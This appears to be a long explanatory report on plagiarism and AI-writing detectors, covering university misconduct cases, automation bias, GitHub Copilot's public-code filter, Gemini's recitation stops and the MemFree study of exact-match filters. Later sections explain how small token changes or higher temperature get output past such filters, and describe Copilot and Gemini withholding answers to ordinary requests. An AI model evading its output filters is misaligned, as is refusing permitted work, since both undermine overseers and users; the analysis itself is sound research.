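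The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Broadley said that AI was involved in about half of the confirmed breaches. If 90 of every 100 referrals concerned AI, only 10 concerned anything else, so ACU could have confirmed at most about 20 breaches, half of them involving AI. Another 25 were dismissed, so at least 55 would have had some other outcome, such as a finding of "poor academic practice", ACU's category for minor lapses. If fewer did, either the 90% figure is too high or some students accused of using AI were found to have broken a different rule.

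Even exact figures on panel decisions would not show how many accusations were false. A panel may dismiss a true accusation for lack of evidence, or uphold a false one because the student kept no drafts.

Before the detector arrived, the *Key Academic Integrity Policy Update* from Australian Catholic University (ACU) told staff to watch for false positives. A later guide, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, said that a flag should not be the sole evidence for an allegation, and that a low or zero score did not rule out AI. But it also said that the tool identified AI text "with 98 per cent confidence". A busy lecturer could easily take that to mean that only 2% of flags are wrong, but the share of wrong flags also depends on how many students use AI.

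Australian Catholic University switched off Turnitin's AI detector on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot, and kept the similarity report (*Turnitin AI indicator tool*, 2025). According to internal documents, it had by then known of problems with the detector for more than a year. Curtin University, also in Australia, disabled the same feature from January 2026 (*Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool*, 2025).

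The University of Melbourne kept it. Its student union told the student magazine Farrago that many early allegations had rested solely on the score, and that staff training and new rules in 2025 had improved matters. The university says it requires staff to consider additional evidence before they report a student.

An accusation can do harm even if the university later drops it. In a 2026 study of 22 students who had faced misconduct allegations, more than half had extremely severe anxiety, according to the University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*. Students most upset by the process may have been the most likely to take part, so the share among all accused students could be lower.

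### Percentage cut-offs

Universities misread similarity scores long before they had AI scores. For *Conceptualisations of and Responses to Plagiarism*, Mphahlele (2019) analysed the policies of 25 of South Africa's 26 public universities and interviewed seven members of plagiarism committees. The universities largely treated the similarity score as a measure of plagiarism. In *Software Is Not the Silver Bullet to Defeat Plagiarism*, Mphahlele and McKenna (2019) report that some of them automatically fail an assignment if its score exceeds a set percentage. Whenever the two researchers ran writing workshops, someone asked what percentage was acceptable.

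A cut-off also encourages students to write for a low score. Mphahlele and McKenna describe students who reword the highlighted passages and resubmit until the score is low enough, much as some arXiv authors do to remove an overlap note. Rewording is easier for students who study in their first language, so a cut-off disadvantages those who don't.

*Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts*, a study of 399 papers submitted to a medical genetics journal, shows that a cut-off score is a poor way to decide whether a paper is plagiarised. One of its authors read the passages that iThenticate had highlighted and counted a paper as plagiarised if at least one sentence took 80% of its words from a published paper. By this strict standard, 66 papers were plagiarised, though in 35 of them the authors had reused their own work. The table, calculated from the study's error rates, shows what would happen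 if the journal flagged every paper above a given score.

| Flag papers above | Plagiarised papers flagged (of 66) | Other papers flagged (of 333) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 172 | 27% |
| 15% | 56 | 65 | 46% |
| 20% | 46 | 31 | 60% |
| 25% | 31 | 11 | 74% |
| 30% | 17 | 4 | 81% |

The study finds that a cut-off of 15% best balances false flags against missed plagiarism, yet more than half of the papers flagged at that level are not plagiarised. At 25%, most flags are correct, but more than half of the plagiarised papers pass. No cut-off can fully separate the two groups, because plagiarised papers scored as low as 9% and others as high as 39%.

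The number of missed papers may be higher, because the reader checked only highlighted passages. A copied sentence that iThenticate did not match counted as original.

Reading the report took about six minutes on average for a plagiarised paper and about one minute for any other. One person could therefore check all 399 papers, more than a year's submissions, in about 12 hours. Reading only the reports for papers scoring above 15% would save roughly half of that time but miss ten plagiarised papers, so a journal of this size has little need for a cut-off. A lecturer with 400 essays to mark in two weeks has more reason to use one, and Mphahlele and McKenna suspect that academics rely on the percentage largely because classes are growing.

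Some staff treat a low score as clearance. In the University of Newcastle's *Turnitin Common Questions and Issues*, staff ask whether a group's submissions are all fine if none scores above 20%, and the answer is no. The *Guide on the Use of Similarity Checkers* from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore compares a student whose 22% comes entirely from the bibliography with one whose 7% is all direct copying. Only the second student has plagiarised.

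Markers without a fixed cut-off differ in what catches their attention. In *Interpreting possible plagiarism using Turnitin*, Grace (2019) asked university nursing lecturers how they used the reports and found no consistent approach. Large blocks of colour on the page were among the things that prompted them to investigate.

### What users are told to do

Turnitin advises against firm thresholds. It suggests that teachers whose institution has one ask the decision-makers to reconsider, and that they talk to a student whose score looks too high. It gives a stronger warning about AI scores, which it says should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty* repeats this warning.

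Some universities have turned this advice into rules. The London School of Economics (LSE) forbids staff to use a percentage threshold even to decide whether to investigate. Its guide, *How to use and interpret Turnitin similarity reports*, shows a report in which LSE's own coversheet accounts for 9% of the text. Queen Mary University of London also tells its staff not to set a threshold. The university says members of its misconduct panels have seen plagiarism in work with low scores, and have also seen very high scores that were no cause for concern.

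The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA), the ombuds service for student complaints in England and Wales, focuses on what happens after a flag. OIA's *Casework note* on AI and misconduct says that the burden of proof is on the university, not the student. The university should give the student all the relevant evidence before any meeting, including the detector's report. Decision-makers should understand the software's limits, consider whether they might be biased against a student's writing style, and give reasons for their decisions.

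Turnitin recommends comparing a submission with the student's earlier work to judge whether copying has occurred. The OIA allows such comparisons but expects the university to say which pieces it is using so that the student can explain any differences.

### Why people accept a wrong flag

Psychologists distinguish two errors of overreliance on machines. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when an instructor fails an honest student because of a high score. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when an instructor leaves a copied essay unread because it scored 5%. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, traces the distinction to research in aviation and healthcare.

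An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strong the effect can be. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
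|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong, although they could see the images and were trained to read them. A lecturer with an AI-writing score has no comparable evidence to check the score against.

The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and made 30% of the later ones wrong, so the figures do not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. But there is evidence that clinicians also accept wrong automated results in practice. *Black Box Warning* reports that in one study, clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly identified atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and some patients received drugs they did not need as a result.

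Overreliance gets worse when people are tired, overloaded or doing repetitive work, according to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*. Universities often review flags under these conditions. When one ACU student complained about a ten-week wait, the university cited the volume of referrals and a lack of staff. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and a vice-president of the staff union, told ABC News that staff were struggling to keep up.

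The base rate probably also affects how much people trust the flags. Axelsson expected operators to ignore alarms when real break-ins were rare, because most alarms would be false. But AI use at Australian universities is common. Jha (2026) reports in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* that between October 2025 and April 2026, Turnitin found some AI writing in 53.6% of the Australian submissions it checked, and more than 80% AI writing in a tenth of them. These are the detector's own counts, but if they are even roughly right, most high scores are correct. A marker who accepts every high score will then usually be right about the AI use, though not always about misconduct, since some assignments allow AI. That marker will have little reason to become more careful, and the few honest students with high scores will look the same as the others who were flagged.

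### Complaints to the Independent Adjudicator

In July 2025, the OIA published six anonymised case summaries titled *AI and academic misconduct*. Five of the cases involved students accused of using AI, and in four the OIA found fault with the university or prompted a settlement. The OIA chose these cases for their lessons, so they don't show how often universities mishandle such cases. Across all complaints to the OIA in 2025, students won or settled about one in five, according to Advance HE, a charity that works with universities.

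In one of the four cases, an autistic student had supplied notes and an essay plan, and pointed out that the software had wrongly flagged an earlier essay. The panel compared the new essay with the student's other work but did not share all of that material, and gave the essay zero. The OIA found that the panel had not properly considered the student's evidence or given enough reasons. The university then reconsidered the case and decided that there had been no misconduct.

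Another university called an international student to a viva, an oral examination, because of a Turnitin flag. It shared none of its evidence beforehand, and in the viva it asked about the subject but not about how the student had written the work. It decided the case on the viva alone, although the student said the long delay since submission had affected their memory. The OIA upheld the student's complaint.

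In a third case, the panel recorded that a student had admitted to using AI to translate and paraphrase. According to the transcript, the student had said only that they looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language. The OIA told the university to reconsider the AI allegation, though it accepted a separate finding that someone else had helped too much with the work.

The fourth student's essay had a high AI score and contained references that did not exist. The student blamed poor record-keeping and produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. According to the OIA, the university upheld the allegation without explaining why this evidence did not persuade it, and later agreed to reconsider.

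In all four cases, the university had a comparison with other essays, a viva or a set of wrong references as well as the flag. The rule that a flag must not be the only evidence is therefore easy to satisfy and gives students limited protection. A panel that already believes the flag may treat a poor memory or a muddled reference as confirmation. These summaries can't prove that this happened, but the invented admission is hard to explain otherwise.

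The university in the fifth case did better. The student had admitted during a viva to using AI for a dissertation, and the panel also weighed draft notes and the student's written and spoken replies. The OIA rejected the student's complaint. In the sixth case, a student ran a marker's feedback through a detector and complained that AI had written part of it. The OIA did not uphold that complaint either.

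Students can appeal to the OIA, but by law it cannot review a university's academic judgement. In 2008, Queen Mary found that 32% of an essay on the Dubai metro by Hazim Mustafa, a master's student, matched a website about railway technology. Mustafa had cited sources at the ends of paragraphs but had not put the copied text in quotation marks. The university found plagiarism. The OIA treated this finding as a matter of academic judgement, which Mustafa challenged in the High Court.

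Males (2013), in *Mustafa v. Independent Adjudicator*, wrote that a finding of plagiarism often, but not always, requires academic judgement. The judge's example of an exception was a student who submits a whole article from the internet as their own. The software would show 100% copying, and nobody would need to exercise judgement. That holds only if someone has already established who wrote the text first, because a 100% score, like Jane's in Turnitin's own example, doesn't establish this.

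### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing reviewers the matched source most obviously helps with text matching. The reader at the genetics journal could usually clear an innocent paper in about a minute when the passages were highlighted. But the radiologists often followed the wrong suggestion even though they could see the evidence, so reviewers also need time and a reason to look. Reviewers can't be shown a matched source for an AI-writing score.

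*Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, summarises flight-simulator experiments that tested several other remedies. People relied less on the automation when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They also did better if they had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system. Universities could easily copy both measures, for instance by requiring a named person to write down what they checked and why it persuaded them. The OIA's demand for reasons has a similar effect.

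In the simulator, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. University misconduct panels may have the same problem, since three people who have all seen the same 84% score may simply agree with it. A second reader who doesn't know the score might do better, but the experiment did not include crews that worked this way.

If markers judged the work before seeing the score, the score could not influence their first reading. In one disciplinary case at the University of Toronto, a marker read an essay twice and gave it 14 out of 20, then saw a similarity score of 51% and investigated. The university used the score only to explain why the marker had looked further, and the panel did not rely on it, so the charge had to rest on what the marker found afterwards. But two careful readings had not revealed the problem, so a university that hid the scores altogether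 would miss some copying.

A university could measure its panels' overreliance on scores by planting test cases. It could add a few essays written before ChatGPT to a panel's caseload, each with an invented high score, and count how many allegations the panel upheld. Copied essays with low scores would test for omission errors in the same way. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment used this approach to measure overreliance, but did not try to reduce it.

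Appeals can correct a wrong accusation, but they come late and few students reach the end of the process. In all four cases where the university later had to reconsider or offered to, it had first rejected the student's own appeal. A complaint to the OIA then took 81 days on average in 2025, according to its operating report. The OIA describes its AI misconduct complaints as few but growing in number, and its figures exclude students who give up earlier. Appeals also don't correct omission errors, because students don't appeal when their work isn't flagged.

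A university can also drop the score, as ACU did. That removes one source of false accusations, but staff still have to decide whom to suspect. ACU's guide lists other possible signs of AI use, including very short editing times, slightly off-topic material and an absence of typing errors. A careful student could easily make no typing errors, and the guide gives no error rate for any of these signs. Six months after ACU switched off the detector, its students were still complaining online about AI accusations, including one who reported being accused of using AI "to create someone's heart rate".

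## GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

GitHub is a website where developers store and share code, much of it in public collections called repositories. Its assistant, Copilot, uses language models to suggest code as a developer types. It also offers a chat and an agent that works through tasks on its own. Open-source licences usually set conditions for reuse, such as crediting the author or publishing changes under the same terms. A developer who accepts a copied suggestion without knowing its source can easily break those conditions.

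Copilot can compare its suggestions with public code and either hide the matches or show where the code appears. The method resembles the text matching universities use to detect plagiarism, but the check has to finish in milliseconds, and the only reviewer is usually the developer using Copilot.

### The 2021 recitation study

Before building the filter, GitHub measured how often Copilot regurgitated code, which the company calls "recitation". Nearly 300 employees used an early version in their daily work. In *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (2021), GitHub examined the 453,780 Python suggestions these employees had received by 7 May 2021. The suggestions covered 396 "user weeks", or calendar weeks in which one person used Copilot on Python.

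A program searched each suggestion for runs of at least 60 "words" that also appeared in Copilot's training code. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, but whitespace did not. An average line of code has ten of these words, so the threshold was about six lines. If a match extended into code the user had already typed, that code counted towards its length.

The search left 473 suggestions, about one in 1,000, for sorting by hand.

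| Result of sorting | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| Near-repeats of another flagged suggestion | 288 |
| Repetitive sequences, standard lists and conventional code | 144 |
| Recitations | 41 |

The repetitive sequences included the same HTML tag repeated many times. The standard lists included prime numbers, stock market tickers and the Greek alphabet. The conventional code performed tasks that nearly everyone solves the same way, such as reading a list from a Wikipedia page with a popular software package. The remaining 41 cases overlapped with existing code in more specific ways. They amount to about one recitation every ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks.

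The line between conventional code and recitation is a matter of judgement. The developers who helped sort the cases marked 34 of them as uncertain, and GitHub published the matched code so that others could draw the line elsewhere.

The estimate leaves out any copy the search missed, because nobody looked through the other 453,307 suggestions. Copies shorter than six lines fell below the threshold, and GitHub admits the tool has trouble with some recitations whose source is obvious to a reader. The participants were GitHub and Microsoft developers, some of whom wrote Python only part of the time. Copilot has used newer models since.

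GitHub said about 17% of the flags were recitations. That would be roughly 80 of the 473, so the figure seems to include repeats of the 41. On this count, the search wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the other suggestions, a lower false positive rate than most plagiarism detectors have. The same base-rate problem still made five out of six flags unhelpful, because the recitations the search found were even rarer, at about one suggestion in 5,700.

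### Why most matches were common code

Training used each file only once, so Copilot could memorize a passage only if many files contained it. All 41 recitations appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. The most frequent was the text of the GNU General Public License, which appeared in the training data more than 700,000 times. Developers have to copy licence texts word for word, so even a genuine recitation can be harmless.

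Copilot was also more likely to recite code in an empty or nearly empty file. The model has little context there, so a common passage from the training data becomes the most likely continuation. Deep inside a program, the surrounding code is unique and leads the model to write something equally specific. One recitation came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class, which people had uploaded in several versions. After the trial, GitHub made Copilot wait until a file had a minimum amount of content, which would have prevented some of the 41 recitations.

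arXiv's rule of ignoring widely shared phrases would not work here. Given these counts, it would probably have discarded nearly all the recitations along with the prime numbers and the Greek alphabet, even though a function with a thousand copies may still have a single author and a licence that requires credit.

### How the filter works

Individual users can choose in their settings to allow or block suggestions that match public code, and companies can choose for their staff. When matches are blocked, Copilot generates one or more candidate suggestions, strips the whitespace, and compares each candidate with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. If it finds a match, it discards the candidate and moves on to the next, according to Salva in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*. The comparison must finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the index covers billions of files.

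The minimum length for a match is about 150 characters, or a few lines of code. Salva applies this figure to the suggestion itself, but GitHub's current documentation says the filter compares the suggestion together with the code around it, "of about 150 characters". If the filter works as the documentation describes, a short completion can count as a match because of what the developer has already typed, as it could in the 2021 study.

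When the setting is "allow", Copilot shows the developer matching suggestions with a reference. If the developer accepts one, Copilot adds a log entry that lists the files containing the same code and the licence of each, or "NOASSERTION" if GitHub found no licence. In Copilot's chat, a link to the matches appears with the answer.

### From blocking to references

The first version of the filter, from June 2022, could only block matching suggestions. Later that year, GitHub's *Preview* said that blocking did not suit every use and promised developers a list of places where matching code appears. A private beta followed in 2023.

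GitHub gave several reasons for the change. Some developers wanted to learn from other people's solutions or to credit them. Others would rather install the original library than paste in a piece of it, but they need to know that the library exists. A developer can also look at the surrounding project before deciding whether to trust the code. Blocking a suggestion withholds both the code and this information.

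The change came late to users of Visual Studio, one of Microsoft's programs for writing code. Copilot kept blocking matching completions there automatically until February 2025, according to Microsoft (2025).

Legal costs may also influence which setting a company chooses. GitHub promises to cover certain legal claims against business customers over Copilot's output. At first, this protection applied only to customers who blocked matches. When references became generally available, GitHub extended it to those who allow matches, provided that they comply with the licences cited. These customers have to work out what each licence requires, which they could avoid by blocking matches.

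A Copilot reference works much like arXiv's overlap notes but is easier to check, because it shows the matching code. It is also private, so a wrong reference wastes some of the developer's time but doesn't harm anyone's reputation.

### What the filter can miss

According to GitHub's 2026 documentation, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. This is the share of suggestions that the filter flags, not the share that Copilot copied or the fraction of copies that the filter catches (its recall). The documentation gives no recall figure, but it lists several limits that show where the filter misses copies.

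The index covers only public GitHub repositories. Copilot's models also learn from public code on other sites, so Copilot can reproduce a function exactly without the filter detecting it if the only public copy is outside GitHub. The filter may miss few such matches, because the passages that models memorise tend to have many copies, and at least one is probably on GitHub. But that copy may carry a different licence from the original, or none, in which case the filter's reference to it will mislead a developer who relies on it.

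GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so it lacks the newest code. This hardly affects recall for memorised code, since a model can't memorise code written after its training. Deleted code is a bigger gap. If a model learned from a repository whose owner took it down before GitHub built the current index, the filter can't match suggestions that reproduce that code.

When matches are allowed, Copilot checks only inline suggestions that the developer has accepted and not altered. Rejected suggestions don't need checking because they never enter the project. Skipping altered ones lowers recall, since a function can remain largely copied after someone renames a variable or deletes a line. Blocking does not have this limit because it happens before the developer sees the suggestion.

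The model itself may also make small changes to the code it reproduces. In 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, typed a short comment asking for a sparse matrix transpose, an operation on tables of mostly zeros. Copilot's top suggestion closely followed code that Davis had written, including the comments. Alex Graveley, Copilot's inventor, replied that the code was "Similar, but different", as DevClass reported. A filter that ignores only whitespace can miss such near-verbatim copies. According to GitHub's current policy page, blocking also covers "a near match", but the page doesn't define how near.

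Copilot's coding agent, which writes code in the background without a developer watching, doesn't apply the "block" setting. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent keeps matching code and highlights it in the session log, with a link to the original. A company that has chosen to block matches therefore still gets them, and someone has to read the logs to notice.

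GitHub could measure the combined effect of these limits with planted cases, as the PAN organisers do for text. It could take functions from public repositories, delete some from the index, make typical edits to others, and count how many the filter still catches.

### Boilerplate

Most unhelpful flags come from boilerplate, code that developers repeat in nearly the same form in project after project. GitHub gives the example of a line that starts an application built with React, a popular toolkit for web pages:

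`const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`

Thousands of files contain this line because it is the conventional way to do the job. It has only 62 characters without spaces, too few to reach the threshold alone, but the lines around it in a new React project are often just as conventional.

GitHub tells developers to test the feature by having Copilot write FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise that many people have solved in much the same way. One of the matches in the sample log is under the GPL-3.0 licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. A developer who took that match at face value might needlessly publish a whole program.

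GitHub found that matches often appear in dozens or hundreds of repositories with conflicting licences. It cites a study of Python in which many matches were too generic to trace to an original. For such code, a long list of references is good evidence that nobody in particular needs credit. A list with only one or two entries deserves more attention, though other copies may exist outside GitHub.

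Blocking boilerplate does more harm than labelling it, because the conventional solution is usually the one the developer wants. If the filter blocks that solution, Copilot may offer a less standard one or, in chat, no answer at all. In December 2024, Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse 'Responsible AI' Refusal* described an open complaint on Microsoft's feedback site about continual messages that a response had matched public code. Microsoft had merged the complaint with the site's most upvoted open issue for Visual Studio, which was about Copilot withholding its answer to a basic question about two testing commands.

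### Google's recitation check

Google runs a similar check on its Gemini models. Google's coding assistant cites the source when it quotes at length, sometimes with the licence, and lets users of one popular editor block such suggestions, according to *How Gemini Code Assist works*. Gemini can also cut off answers in products that other developers build on it. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists "RECITATION" among the reasons for ending an answer and defines it as content that "may be a recitation from a source".

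Developers have complained about these stops for years. In the forum thread *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, one developer reported failures when asking for the numbers from 1 to 100 in words, or for a list of 30 cities. Another could not get the API to write a simple function that creates a database table, although the same request worked on Gemini's website. These outputs resemble the standard lists and conventional code that GitHub separated out by hand in 2021, because matching text appears all over the web but is no one's original work.

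Other complaints involve text the user supplied. A developer in the same thread wanted Gemini to sort information from job advertisements and reported that about 95% of the requests failed. Daniel, in *finishReason*, describes a legal assistant that summarises contracts and court reports uploaded by its users. In one case, the request contained more than 255,000 tokens, and Gemini's answer stopped after 347. Martin_Phee, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, had processed 24,000 documents from the US Food and Drug Administration before the errors began. The source Gemini gave was a patent application that was not among the documents.

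Forum posts show that the problem has persisted through several generations of models. A log in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* records recitation stops in June 2026. The posts can't show how often this happens, since people whose requests succeed have no reason to post.

Google could avoid many of the false blocks on text the user supplied by ignoring any match that also appears in the request, much as MOSS ignores code the instructor handed out. Repeating text the user already has reveals nothing new, even if someone else owns the copyright.

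Martin_Phee was advised to make the request more distinctive and raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model output less probable words more often. This may well get an answer past the filter, much as rewording gets a paper past arXiv's check. But it is a poor remedy for someone who needs a document's exact wording, because the answer passes by differing from the document.

Microsoft sells a check that uses the same code-matching service as Copilot but an old index, and warns that it doesn't detect code added to GitHub after 6 April 2023. For ordinary text, its thresholds depend on the type of work. It flags more than 11 words of a song's lyrics as harmful, but allows up to 200 characters of a news article. For recipes, it exempts lists of ingredients and basic cooking instructions, and flags stories or unusually creative descriptions of 40 characters or more. Exempting whole types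 of content is one way to deal with boilerplate, but somebody has to define each type in advance.

### Tracing generated code to its source

The model may not have learned the code from the public repository where a match is found. Several researchers have built tools that search more widely, or search the training data itself. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) extends Copilot with a web search, which can find code outside GitHub. A language model proposes links, and the tool then compares the code on each page with the generated code. This comparison is necessary because up to 48% of the links that Gemini offered as sources in earlier work by Bifolco and others were unrelated to the code.

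*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for searching training data that has the two stages of a plagiarism detector. First, a small language model turns the generated fragment into an embedding, and a database returns the 100 stored snippets with the most similar embeddings. The software then uses winnowing to fingerprint the fragment and these candidates, and ranks the candidates by the share of fingerprints they have in common with the fragment.

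To test the method, the researchers cut fragments from 100,000 snippets of public code and searched for the snippet each came from. In half of the fragments, they replaced some frequently used names with random strings, to imitate a model that adapts code to a new project. A search scored 1 if the right snippet came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table gives the average score as a percentage.

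| Fragment length | Embeddings alone | Winnowing alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 5.5% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 21.9% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 53.8% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 81.2% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 90.5% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| 480 tokens | 98.8% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

Every version fails on short fragments because many snippets contain the same few tokens. The combined method works well at 60 tokens (about six and a half lines), which is close to the threshold GitHub chose in 2021. OLMoTrace, which looks for exact runs of tokens, scored only 44.3% at 60 tokens because each replaced name breaks a run, though the researchers tested it only on the renamed fragments.

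The main advantage over winnowing alone is speed. When the collection grows tenfold, a search with winnowing takes about eleven times as long, whereas the embedding search barely slows down. Gurioli and colleagues project that the embedding search would take only milliseconds with 100 billion snippets, and ranking the 100 candidates adds about 0.3 milliseconds. However, the method requires computing and storing an embedding for every snippet beforehand. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, so a billion snippets would need about 4 terabytes at four bytes per number. Running the small model on each new fragment also takes time.

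These accuracy figures are probably higher than a real monitor would achieve. The collection was tiny compared with the billions of snippets in a modern training set, and accuracy fell as the researchers enlarged it. The fragments came from existing code, not from a model's output. Every fragment also had its source in the collection, so the test could not measure how often the method wrongly attributes original code to someone.

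The method always returns its closest candidates, even when none of them is the source. Gurioli and colleagues argue that many of these wrong answers are still useful because they are highly similar to the fragment, but their own ratings support this only weakly. A language model scored each pair from 1 (unrelated code) to 5 (code clearly derived from the fragment). At 60 tokens, the true sources averaged 4.5 and the wrong answers 2.2. A developer would need a minimum score below which the tool reports no source, and the study does not set one.

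Using the method also requires the training data, which most AI companies keep private. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of that data, but a summary doesn't include the code needed to check a function for matches.

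## Exact-match filters on language models and the near-copies they miss

Outsiders can't measure how many copies Copilot's filter misses, because they don't have its exact algorithm or its models' training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues therefore built their own filter, MemFree, for models whose training data is public (*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). MemFree stops almost every verbatim copy, so the copying that remains shows what exact matching misses even when it works as intended.

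### Checking each token before it appears

A filter that checks finished text has to discard whatever it catches and have the model start again. If the model has memorised a passage strongly enough, it may reproduce it on every attempt, and the user gets no answer. MemFree instead checks the text as the model writes. Before the model emits each token, MemFree looks up the ten-token run that the token would complete. If the run is in the training data, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, and the model takes the next most likely token.

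The training data was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Searching all of it at every token would be impractical, so Ippolito and colleagues stored its ten-token runs in a Bloom filter. They left out runs that occur fewer than ten times, because models mostly memorise repeated text. This shrank the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. One processor core can do 10,000 look-ups in about 50 milliseconds, so the check adds almost no delay.

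### The arithmetic of a Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, all set to 0 at first. To store an item, the software applies k hash functions to it. Each function points to one bit, and the software sets those bits to 1. To look up an item, it computes the same k positions. If any of those bits is 0, the item isn't in the filter. If all of them are 1, the item is probably there, but other items may have set the same bits by coincidence. The probability of such a false alarm is approximately

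p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

where n is the number of stored items (not the length of an n-gram). The term e^(−kn/m) is the chance that a given bit is still 0 once the filter is full, and a false alarm requires all k bits to be 1.

With 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, e^(−0.7) is about 0.497, so the false-positive rate p is about 0.503^7, or 0.8%. MemFree has a similar rate, about 1%. A 500-token answer needs about 500 look-ups. At a rate of 0.8%, the filter will raise about four false alarms on average even if the answer is entirely original, and the chance of at least one is about 98%.

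This is tolerable in MemFree because each false alarm replaces only one token. A filter that withheld the whole answer after a single match would block nearly every original answer of this length. To block only 1% of them, it would need a p of about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. That takes roughly 22.5 bits per item and 16 hash functions, which would increase MemFree's filter from 1.6 gigabytes to about 3.8. Withholding an answer only after several matches in a row would also help, since such runs rarely occur by chance.

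Extra memory doesn't stop the filter from blocking ordinary phrases that are in the training data. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers in standard language benchmarks and found that the filter would block names of laws, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. The problem was worse in languages other than English. In one benchmark, the filter matched 4.7% of the ten-token runs in the English version and 42.9% in the Russian one. The GPT-Neo models they tested have a vocabulary built for English that splits Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a few words. A limit counted in tokens is therefore much stricter in some languages than others.

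### What the filter let through

Ippolito and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile, then compared the next 50 tokens each model generated with the original. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 continuations exactly without an exact-match filter and four with it. All four came from text that occurs fewer than ten times in the Pile and so was not in the filter.

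Many of the other outputs were still recognisable copies. The earlier sentence about the flood shows how this can happen, if each word counts as one token. The first nine words pass. The tenth, "spring", would complete a ten-word run from the source, so the filter refuses it. If the next most likely word is "early", the model can continue like this:

> The river flooded the lower town twice in the early spring of 1931, and most families moved uphill.

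Every ten-word run in this sentence contains "early", so the filter blocks nothing more, even though all 17 original words remain in order. In a longer passage, changing one token in every ten can be enough to avoid the filter, which leaves 90% of the text intact.

Ippolito and colleagues measured such near-copies with BLEU, a score from machine translation. It is a geometric average of the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs in the output that also occur in the original, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Identical texts score 1, and the altered flood sentence scores about 0.84. They counted anything above 0.75 as a near-copy. This threshold is strict, since every example they read above it was clearly memorised, and so were some below it.

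Even without a filter, counting near-copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the measured amount of memorisation. With MemFree on, the average BLEU score was about 0.6 at every model size. That average includes outputs that never resembled the original, so it doesn't give the share of copies that survived. The number of tokens MemFree replaced is more informative, and it was below five in most of the 50-token outputs.

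Many of the near-copies that got past the filter were lists of numbers, so not all of them matter. The filter also made 0.16% of the outputs noticeably more similar to the original than they would have been without it.

### Why the model returns to the passage

When a filter blocks one token, the passage is still in the model's weights, and the earlier words in the context still make the original continuation likely. The next most likely token is often a small variation, such as a synonym or a different punctuation mark, after which the model can continue reproducing the passage. Lemley and Cooper note that a model may memorise many near-exact variants of a passage.

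*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* counts a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if its Levenshtein distance from the original is at most five. This distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The altered flood sentence has a distance of 1, counted in words. A position-by-position comparison would find eight mismatches because the extra word shifts everything after it.

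Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of reproducing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and at least a 71.6% chance of producing either the exact text or a near-copy. If a filter discarded exact copies and had the model try again, about two-thirds of the outputs that passed the filter would be near-copies.

The problem grows with the size of the model. The researchers counted passages from the novel that Llama 2 had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing near-verbatim, but a smaller chance of reproducing exactly. The version with 7 billion parameters had 76 such passages, and the version with 70 billion had 1,606. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the chance of an exact copy was zero under the sampling method they used. In one case, the model had a 77.7% chance of producing the passage with an extra space after a dash. The MemFree experiment used GPT-Neo, which was smaller than most of these models,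 so it may understate how much gets past an exact-match filter today.

Any capable model could guess some near-copies without having memorised them, just as it could guess some short exact matches. Cooper and colleagues therefore set their threshold for memorisation above the probability that a model gives to comparable text it never saw in training. In the near-verbatim study, allowing five edits raised the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce from 1.42% to 2.57%. The rate stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so the extra matches were probably real memorisation.

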